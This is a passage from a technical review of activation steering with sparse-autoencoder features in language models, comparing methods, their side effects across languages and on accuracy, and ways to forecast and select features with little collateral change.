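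Steering with SAE features did worse than prompting on the 9-billion-parameter model in the English part of the language test. Steering with a feature matched to the concept raised expression of the concept by 0.20 points, but lowered relevance by 0.30 and fluency by 0.23. Prompting raised expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.04 each. The concepts came from a list of SAE feature labels, which should have given the features an advantage.

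The composite can understate how much a method changes the model because it keeps the signs of the changes, so an improvement on one metric offsets harm on another. SteeringSafety's entanglement score avoids this problem. Weak steering did sometimes raise scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With some methods, the gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction, so these gains seem to depend on the concept and not on small disturbances in general.

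Simple differences of averages kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few training examples, while several of the strongest methods needed many more. The result could also depend on which examples were used. For A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, the average gain in the smaller model was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across training sets. The score combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, so it doesn't show whether wider side effects also depend on the examples.

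### Side effects in other languages

SteerScope's language test uses 50 concepts and the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It compares each steered reply with the unsteered model in the same language, so a model doesn't lose points for writing worse Korean to begin with. The table shows some results for the 2-billion-parameter model. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

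| Method | Gain in expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR (learned direction, adjusts its strength to each token) | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a network writes the vector) | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
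| SAE feature | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.13 → 0.28 |
| FLAS (a network moves the activation in steps) | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

For most methods, the intended effect was about as strong in the other languages as in English, but the side effects were larger. In the smaller model, 13 methods worked well enough in English for a fair comparison, and 11 of them lost more relevance in the other languages, while 9 lost more fluency. In the larger model, 14 of 15 such methods lost more relevance and 10 lost more fluency. FLAS was an exception in the smaller model, where its intended effect fell by more than half.

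Steering with a difference of averages does more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency, but a tester who measured only expression would conclude that it transfers perfectly. Testers therefore need to measure collateral change separately on new kinds of prompts, even when they know the intended effect is consistent there.

### What steering SAE features can cost

In 2024, Anthropic tried to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet by steering its features. Besides causing off-target effects, the steering varied considerably in effectiveness between features and between areas of evaluation, according to *Mind the Performance Gap*.

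*Mind the Performance Gap* measures the loss of accuracy caused by steering. It tests Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer finds SAE features that distinguish texts with and without that quality, then sets their values. The study used 14 descriptions and 171 MMLU questions, and asked two Llama models to reason before answering. A judge rated how coherent each reply was and how well it matched the description. Each table cell gives the result for the 8-billion-parameter model first, then the 70-billion-parameter model.

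| Method | Match to description | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.8 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 4.9 | 64.1% / 85.5% |
| Prompting | 3.0 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 4.9 | 66.2% / 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 / 3.6 | 2.2 / 3.9 | 46.3% / 73.4% |
| Both | 3.9 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 4.4 | 52.9% / 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points in the smaller model and about 12 in the larger one. Accuracy fell most for styles that don't suit exam questions. In the smaller model, steering towards an educational style reduced accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, while steering towards concise answers reduced it only to 60.8%.

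Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect missing answers rather than lost knowledge, because the study marked a reply wrong if it lacked an answer in the required format, as incoherent replies often did. The study also used the steering strengths that Auto Steer selected. A weaker setting might have lowered accuracy less and changed the style less, so the results apply to the tool as configured, not to SAE steering at every strength.

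Differences in intervention strength may also help explain why Siu and colleagues found reasoning almost unaffected, because their usual procedure excluded settings that noticeably changed predictions on ordinary instructions. The two studies also used different methods, so strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How a benchmark can miss collateral change

Some prompts give a behaviour no opportunity to appear, as with the encyclopedia texts discussed earlier. In the worked example, the prompt about the sorting bug scored 1.0 at every strength, because there is little reason to express empathy in a reply about code. The prompts in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* are meant to make each group of behaviours possible without asking for them. For refusal, they are requests that the model might reasonably either refuse or answer.

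Prompts where a behaviour cannot occur also dilute the effect measured on prompts where it can. If steering shifts a behaviour by 0.6 points in one of six equally large prompt sets and not at all in the others, the average shift is 0.1. The smallest effect the study could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12, so it might miss this one. A tester worried about a particular behaviour should score it separately on the prompts where it can occur, and use more than 16 of them.

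Opposite effects can also cancel, as they can in a feature panel. Suppose steering raises empathy by 0.5 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. Averaging the absolute slopes would reveal the effect, but random variation would make every entry positive, even where steering has no effect. One solution is to split each prompt's samples in half, calculate a shift from each half, multiply the two shifts, and average the products over prompts. The average in this example is 0.25, and its square root is the typical shift of 0.5. Where steering has no effect, the products are as often negative as positive, so they average about zero.

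Finally, a benchmark measures only the behaviours that someone thought to include. Adding more general ability tests doesn't necessarily help. Goyal and Daumé's steered models mostly passed such tests, as well as the test on plain harmful requests, but still became easier to manipulate. It is more useful to list the behaviours closest to the target and test those under difficult conditions.

### When internal and behavioural measures disagree

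A feature panel and a behavioural test can give different results for the same intervention. Many later features may change without altering the reply, for instance when the model is already almost certain of its next word. Small internal changes can also add up over a long reply. Suppose steering raises the chance of an unnecessary warning from 2% to 5% per sentence. The chance of at least one warning in a 20-sentence reply then rises from 33% to 64%. A panel that measures only one token position, as Duan's does, may show very little change.

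*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the most direct evidence on how closely changes in activations match changes in behaviour. It used unsteered text to train linear probes, simple formulas that estimate each behaviour's score from the activations four or five layers after the steering site. It then steered the models, measured how the activations changed, and used the probes to estimate the effect on each behaviour. These estimates had rank correlations of only 0.27 to 0.45 with the changes the judge found in the replies. Noise in the judge's scores can't explain such low correlations, because it would still have allowed values of about 0.8 to 0.9.

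The original probes missed some of the information in the activations. When the study refitted them to the measured side effects of other steered behaviours, the correlations for new behaviours rose to 0.65–0.70. The original probes probably did worse partly because they were trained on ordinary text, and steering produces activations unlike those in ordinary text. A feature panel could have a similar problem, since people usually label SAE features from ordinary text too. A feature labelled "empathy" might become more active under steering without the replies becoming more empathetic.

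Neither measure can replace the other. A behavioural test shows whether a side effect appears in the model's replies, but only for the behaviours it covers. A panel can suggest behaviours the test leaves out. For example, if steering humour also increases the activation of a medical-advice feature, the tester can add health prompts and check whether the replies change.

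## Predicting both measures before steering, and choosing features by them

Measuring both properties takes many runs of the model. Duan needed 14,400 steered runs to cover 300 features. At that rate, a dictionary of 32,768 features would need about 1.6 million runs, and one of 131,072 about 6.3 million. Behavioural tests are even slower. The cross-effect matrices in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* took about 128,000 steered replies per model and, going by the study's figures, roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours. A tester could avoid most of this work by predicting the results from properties available before steering, then measuring only the most promising features.

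### Four families of predictors

Duan tried four families of predictors. Decoder geometry needs only the SAE's weights. It covers the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the cosine similarity between them, and how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is. Crowding is the average overlap with the $K$ closest decoder directions, written $g_1$ to $g_K$:

$$G_f = \frac{|\cos(d_f, g_1)| + \dots + |\cos(d_f, g_K)|}{K}$$

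If the three closest directions have cosine similarities of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3 with $d_f$, crowding is 0.43 for $K=3$. Pushing along a crowded direction also changes the readings along its neighbours, so crowding may predict collateral change.

Activation statistics describe how a feature behaves in ordinary text, including how often it is active, how strongly, and how evenly its activity is spread across the texts. Co-activation statistics describe which other features are active at the same time, and how many. Both require running the model on unsteered text.

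The last family estimates a feature's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix:

$$r_f = W_U d_f$$

This is roughly the effect steering would have if it did not change the later blocks' outputs. Duan uses the length of $r_f$, its largest entry, and how concentrated it is on a few tokens. The actual effect also includes the changes in the later blocks' outputs, which vary from text to text, so $r_f$ should be more informative when few blocks follow the steering site.

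### How well the predictions work

To combine the predictors, Duan used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of them while penalising large weights:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \sum_f \big(y_f - \beta_0 - x_f\cdot\beta\big)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

Here $x_f$ holds the standardised predictors for feature $f$ and $y_f$ is the measured score. The penalty helps because many of the predictors overlap and there are only 300 features to learn from. Duan split the features into five groups, predicted each group with weights fitted to the other four, and calculated the rank correlation between predictions and measurements. If the predictions and measurements both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a rank correlation of 0.55 means that the predictions put about 69% of random pairs of features in the right order.

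The main set of predictors did not include activation strength. Averaged over eight measures, the set's rank correlation was higher than that of firing frequency alone by 0.451 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.421 in Pythia-70M, 0.390 in GPT-2-small and 0.193 in Gemma-2-2B. It was also higher than that of a baseline built from activation strength, by 0.18 to 0.39.

The Llama average is not comparable with the other three because it covers a different set of measures. It includes effect size, which is easy to predict from the length of the decoder direction and says nothing about modularity. Without effect size, Llama's average gain is 0.41. In the other models, half of the eight measures are versions of the consistency score. Individual measures give a fairer comparison:

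| Model | Signed consistency | Later features moved | Strongest single predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding (0.47 with features moved) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Length of $r_f$ (0.39 with features moved); crowding (−0.36 with consistency) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Encoder length (0.35 with consistency) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Length of $r_f$ (0.46 with features moved); decoder length (0.37 with consistency) |

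The single predictors in the last column are the best of a couple of hundred combinations of predictor and measure. With 300 features, the best of that many unrelated combinations would typically reach a correlation of about 0.17 by chance. The correlations in the column are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though some are probably a little too high.

No predictor led in every model. Decoder directions differ in length only in the Llama dictionary, so length could not predict anything in the other three. Crowding was most useful in the two most crowded dictionaries, where crowding averaged 0.39 and 0.37, compared with 0.26 in Llama and 0.18 in Gemma. The four models differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot establish why a predictor works, but it does show that a tester can't apply weights fitted on one model to another. Duan concludes that the method transfers better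 than any particular predictor.

The predictions of how many later features move also look more useful than they are, because they are for the raw count. A feature with a long $r_f$ tends to have a large effect and to move many later features, so predicting the count is partly predicting effect size. Duan reports how well the predictors work for the count per unit of effect only for Llama, where the correlation falls from 0.63 to 0.47.

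### Testing the predictions on new features

A rank correlation does not show how much a tester gains by following the predictions. To find out, Duan combined the two measures into one score for each feature:

$$Q_f = Z(S_{\text{abs}}) - Z\big(\log(1 + C_{0.05}/E)\big)$$

$Z$ expresses a value as the number of standard deviations above or below the average feature. A feature whose consistency is one standard deviation above average and whose log collateral is half a standard deviation below average has a $Q$ of 1.5.

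Duan fitted a ridge model to $Q$ on some of the measured features and used it to rank the rest. After keeping only features with a middling predicted effect size, so that the groups would be comparable, Duan took the top-ranked features as the predicted-clean group and the bottom-ranked as the predicted-messy group, and drew a random group from the remainder. Each group had 25 to 32 features. Duan then steered all of them on Wikipedia text that had played no part in the earlier measurements. These are the results for the main set of predictors in each model, which was geometry alone for GPT-2 and everything except activation strength for the others:

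| Model | Consistency, clean / messy | p | Collateral per unit of effect, clean / messy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 0.000004 | 3.49 / 4.01 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.00000001 | 0.682 / 0.707 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.433 / 0.450 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.209 / 0.281 | 0.0001 |

The clean group did significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2, where it had 13% less collateral change. In Pythia, it did better only on consistency. In Llama, it did better only on collateral change, by 26%, and the 4% improvement in Gemma is too small to matter much in practice.

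Comparing the best-ranked features with the worst-ranked exaggerates the benefit, since someone without predictions would pick features at random. In GPT-2, the clean group was more consistent than the random group by 0.032, less than half of its lead over the messy group. Its collateral change was also lower than the random group's (3.49 against 3.83), but not significantly. In Gemma, the clean and random groups had nearly the same collateral score (0.433 and 0.434). The predictions for Gemma helped identify unusually bad features but not unusually good ones.

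### Three checks on the result

If features with large effects happened to be more consistent, anything that predicted effect size would also seem to predict consistency. Duan therefore residualised consistency, subtracting an estimate based on effect size and natural activation strength, and tried to predict what was left. The rank correlation for signed consistency stayed at about 0.55 in GPT-2 and fell from 0.59 to 0.49 in Pythia, from 0.45 to 0.37 in Llama and from 0.40 to 0.24 in Gemma. In Gemma, the predictions also had larger errors than guessing the average for every feature. Duan applied this check only to consistency, so effect size could still distort the results for collateral change.

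The second check corrects for the number of tests. With eight main comparisons, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05 even if the predictions are worthless. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. GPT-2's collateral result has the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.020, and multiplying it by four gives 0.079, which is no longer significant. This result still passes the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The consistency results in GPT-2 and Pythia and the collateral results in Gemma and Llama pass both.

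Duan checked whether groups matched on predicted effect size also had similar effects when steered. The effects were similar in GPT-2 and almost identical in Llama (12.82 and 12.85). In Pythia, the clean group's effects were 14% larger. In Gemma they were only 1.5% larger, but this difference accounts for nearly half of the small reduction in collateral change per unit of effect. Features in Gemma's clean group moved 14.8 later features on average, compared with 15.1 for the messy group, and dividing by a slightly larger effect widened the gap.

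The best-supported results on the two measures are therefore Llama's reduction in collateral change and GPT-2's gain in consistency. Both come from weak pushes on encyclopedia text. In the earlier strength sweep, GPT-2's collateral advantage was no longer significant when Duan doubled $\alpha$.

### A larger dictionary for the same model

The predictions remained useful when Duan switched Llama from dictionaries of about 32,000 features to dictionaries of about 128,000. Their average gain over firing frequency fell from 0.451 to 0.420, and the residualised correlation for signed consistency rose from 0.37 to 0.40.

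With the main set of predictors, the selected clean features no longer differed significantly from the selected messy ones on either main measure. With the direct-logit predictors alone, the clean features were more consistent (0.258 against 0.210, p = 0.012) but caused about as much collateral change as the messy ones.

Duan interprets this as a sign that dictionary size affects which measure improves, but the evidence is weak. In the larger dictionary, the main set still cut collateral change by 16% (p = 0.09) and raised consistency by 0.038 (p = 0.08), a bigger gain in consistency than in the smaller dictionary. With groups this small, whether a result is significant can easily depend on chance. The only significant result on the main measures was also one of six comparisons in this experiment, and a Holm correction would raise its p-value to 0.07. The safer conclusion is that a selection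 rule that worked with one dictionary needs a new test with another, even for the same model and layer.

### Whether to use one score or two

A combined score is convenient because it gives a single ranking. It also makes a tester less likely to pick features that do well on one measure and very badly on the other. In GPT-2, ranking by it identified features that were better on both.

Two very different features can also have the same $Q$. Suppose feature A is 2 standard deviations above average in consistency and 1 above average in collateral change, while feature B is 0.5 standard deviations below average in consistency and 1.5 below average in collateral change. Both have a $Q$ of 1. Someone testing whether a label describes a feature's role would prefer A, and someone deploying a steered model would probably prefer B.

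Standardising also gives one standard deviation of consistency the same weight as one of collateral change, even if features differ too little in consistency to matter in practice. It makes the score depend on which features are in the sample, so a $Q$ of 1 in one model is not equivalent to a $Q$ of 1 in another.

A forecast of a combined score also tends to follow whichever half is easier to predict. In Gemma, the absolute consistency score was almost unpredictable, with a rank correlation of 0.03, so half of $Q$ added noise to the ranking. Absolute consistency was also the wrong measure for that model, because it counts effects that point against the average toward consistency. Signed consistency was predictable there, with a rank correlation of 0.40.

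Because of these problems, it is better to predict the two measures separately. A tester can then set a minimum for each and rank the features that meet both by the measure that matters more for the intended use. If the forecast for one measure is no better than chance, the tester can ignore that forecast and measure directly instead.

### Forecasting effects on behaviour

Duan's predictors estimate how much collateral change a feature causes but not which behaviours it affects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* predicts individual entries of the cross-effect matrix, using 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. The forecast has two parts, both fitted by ridge regression:

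- a matrix $W$ that estimates the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steering layer
- the linear probes described earlier, with $r_j$ as the probe for behaviour $j$.

If $v_i$ is the direction that steers behaviour $i$, then $Wv_i$ is the estimated change at the later layer, and the predicted effect on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Suppose a model has two dimensions, with steering directions (1, 0) for humour and (0, 1) for empathy. $W$ changes the humour direction to (1, −0.5) and leaves the empathy direction unchanged. The probes are (1, 0.3) for humour and (0, 1) for empathy. The predicted effect of steering humour on empathy is then −0.5, and that of steering empathy on humour is +0.3. The two predictions can differ because each uses the steered behaviour's direction and the measured behaviour's probe.

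The study tested the forecast on steered behaviours whose effects it had not used for fitting. The main test covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39 in this test, and 0.22 to 0.30 across all 67 behaviours. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, 68% to 78% had the right sign, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

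That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The cosine similarity between two steering directions, a much simpler predictor, got 66%, 75% and 67% of signs right among its own top tenth, against 68%, 78% and 71% for the forecast. These differences were not distinguishable from zero. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks a steered behaviour's side effects better overall and that it covers behaviours with no known working steering direction.

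The forecast is also poor at finding the largest side effects. Only about a fifth of the effects in the measured top tenth were also in its predicted top tenth, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those. Ranking behaviours by how much they changed on average under other steering directions worked better. Typically, two or three of the top five behaviours in this ranking were among the largest measured effects, compared with one or two for the forecast. But this ranking requires a cross-effect matrix that has already been measured. A tester who has one can use its column averages to decide which behaviours to check, and the forecast to guess which way they will move.

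A single number, the length of $Wv_i$, may be more useful than 67 predictions for choosing between directions. Its rank correlation with total collateral change was 0.51 to 0.79. Part of this correlation comes from the study's choice of strengths, because it steered less strongly along disruptive directions to keep the text coherent. Controlling for strength lowered the correlation to 0.60 in Gemma-3-12B, 0.56 in Qwen2.5-7B, and an uncertain 0.27 in Gemma-3-4B.

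### Why cosine similarity can fail

Many researchers check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between a steering direction and the direction for a behaviour they want to protect. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect whichever of the two behaviours is steered. In the two-dimensional example, where the effects are −0.5 and +0.3, the best single prediction is −0.1, which is off by 0.4 in both cases and has the wrong sign for the second. Such pairs of opposite effects are fairly common in the measured matrices.

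In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, ordinary cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in held-out effects in the three models. Adjusted versions raised the maximum to 23%, but the best version differed between models, and finding it required measuring the effects.

Symmetry only partly explains such low figures. Any matrix can be split into a symmetric part, which is the same in both directions, and a remainder. The symmetric part held roughly 60% of the total squared size of the effects, though this figure is somewhat too high because it includes each behaviour's effect on itself. A symmetric measure could therefore, in principle, do much better than 23%. Cosine similarity also misses much of the symmetric part, perhaps because it ignores how later layers transform the push.

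The failure matters most for safety checks. Across the steered behaviours, similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusals, so a tester who finds that a steering direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction learns little about whether steering will weaken refusals.

An experiment with word meanings had a different result. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposites. They prompted Llama models to choose which end of a scale fit each of 360 words, then steered the model's representation of the word along a different scale. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it soft. On average, the spillover from one scale to another was roughly proportional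 to the cosine similarity between their directions. This held in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and in two Qwen models. The 70-billion-parameter model was harder to steer in general. Both the intended effect and the spillover were much weaker, so its scales were not necessarily more independent.

Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the representation of one word and measured a choice between two adjectives from the same kind of scale as the steering direction. They averaged over hundreds of words and did not examine whether spillover was equal in both directions. The behaviour study instead steered every token of long replies and scored them on qualities as different as humour and minimal code changes, where steering can affect one behaviour by changing another.

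The propagation formula suggests that cosine similarity should work when the later layers leave the push unchanged and the model reads each behaviour along the same direction that steers it. In that case, $\hat M_{ij}$ reduces to $v_i\cdot v_j$, which is the cosine similarity for directions of length 1. Closely related word meanings may nearly meet these conditions, but broad behaviours apparently do not. For SAE features, overlap between directions is therefore a reasonable first guide to which similar concepts will change together, but low overlap is weak evidence that a feature is safe to steer.

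### Selecting features that affect the output

A feature also has to do something useful. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* selects features by an output score that takes one steered run per feature. The method first lists the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. It then steers the feature strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and finds the listed token $t$ that ranks highest. With $p_t$ as that token's probability, $r_t$ as its rank and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, the score is approximately

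$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r_t}{|V|}\right) p_t$$

One feature whose listed tokens were forms of "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Another, whose listed tokens were forms of "primary", scored almost zero. It was active on "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect before the model started repeating "school". In a sample of 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, few scored highly both for affecting the output and for being active on the tokens they promote. A tester who picks features by their top activating texts will therefore often pick ones that steer badly.

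Removing features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench, which rates steered replies from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following instructions and being fluent. The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the scores AxBench originally reported. In the paper's own results, filtering raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail, whereas the competing methods were scored on every concept.

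*Steering LLMs?* instead uses labelled data to find features whose activity matches the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It then discards features with low output scores and chooses a steering strength for each one that remains. On several sites, the selected features performed about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had on AxBench, and so well above simple baselines such as the difference of averages. Prompting still did better, but it also did better with these tags than with AxBench's own concepts, so the tags may be easier.

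Removing the output score from this procedure made only a modest difference, so good labels and individually chosen strengths may matter more. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that, in three models, selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token worked better than selecting them by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity most closely tracked a behaviour were often not the best for steering, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well.

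Some features respond only to pushes too strong to be practical. *Look Before You Steer* measured how strong a push each feature needed, after discarding features that barely changed the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 failed to respond within the range tested.

None of these selection methods tests modularity. The output score uses a single prompt, so it can't measure consistency, and it doesn't count changes to other features. Choosing features with large effects may increase collateral change, since features with a longer $r_f$ changed more of the later features in both Pythia and Llama. Selection by output effect is best used to remove features that don't work, before a separate comparison of consistency and collateral change.

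### A procedure for choosing features

1. **Remove features that do not work.** One steered run per feature is enough for a rough output score. The threshold should be low, because a feature can be useful without promoting the tokens on its list.

2. **Measure a random sample.** A few hundred of the remaining features are enough to fit a forecast. The tester should score consistency and collateral change at the strength intended for use.

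3. **Fit a separate forecast for each measure and test it on held-out features.** For roughly bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.5 means that the top tenth of predictions should average about 0.9 standard deviations better than a random choice. At 0.2, the gain is only about 0.35, which may not justify the effort.

4. **Rank the remaining features and make a shortlist.** The shortlist should include some randomly chosen features, so that the tester can see whether the forecast helped.

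5. **Measure the shortlist on fresh texts.** This means checking efficacy, consistency and collateral change directly, at equal effect sizes where possible, and running behavioural tests on any features intended for use. A good forecast is a reason to test a feature and cannot replace the test.

6. **Measure again after a change.** A new model, layer, dictionary or steering strength can change both the scores and the predictors that work. The tester can keep the same procedure but needs to collect a new sample and refit the forecasts.

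For a dictionary of 32,768 features, this procedure takes about 60,000 steered runs: one per feature for the output score, 48 texts for each of 300 sampled features, and 256 texts for each of 50 shortlisted features. That is about 4% of the runs needed to measure every feature on 48 texts.
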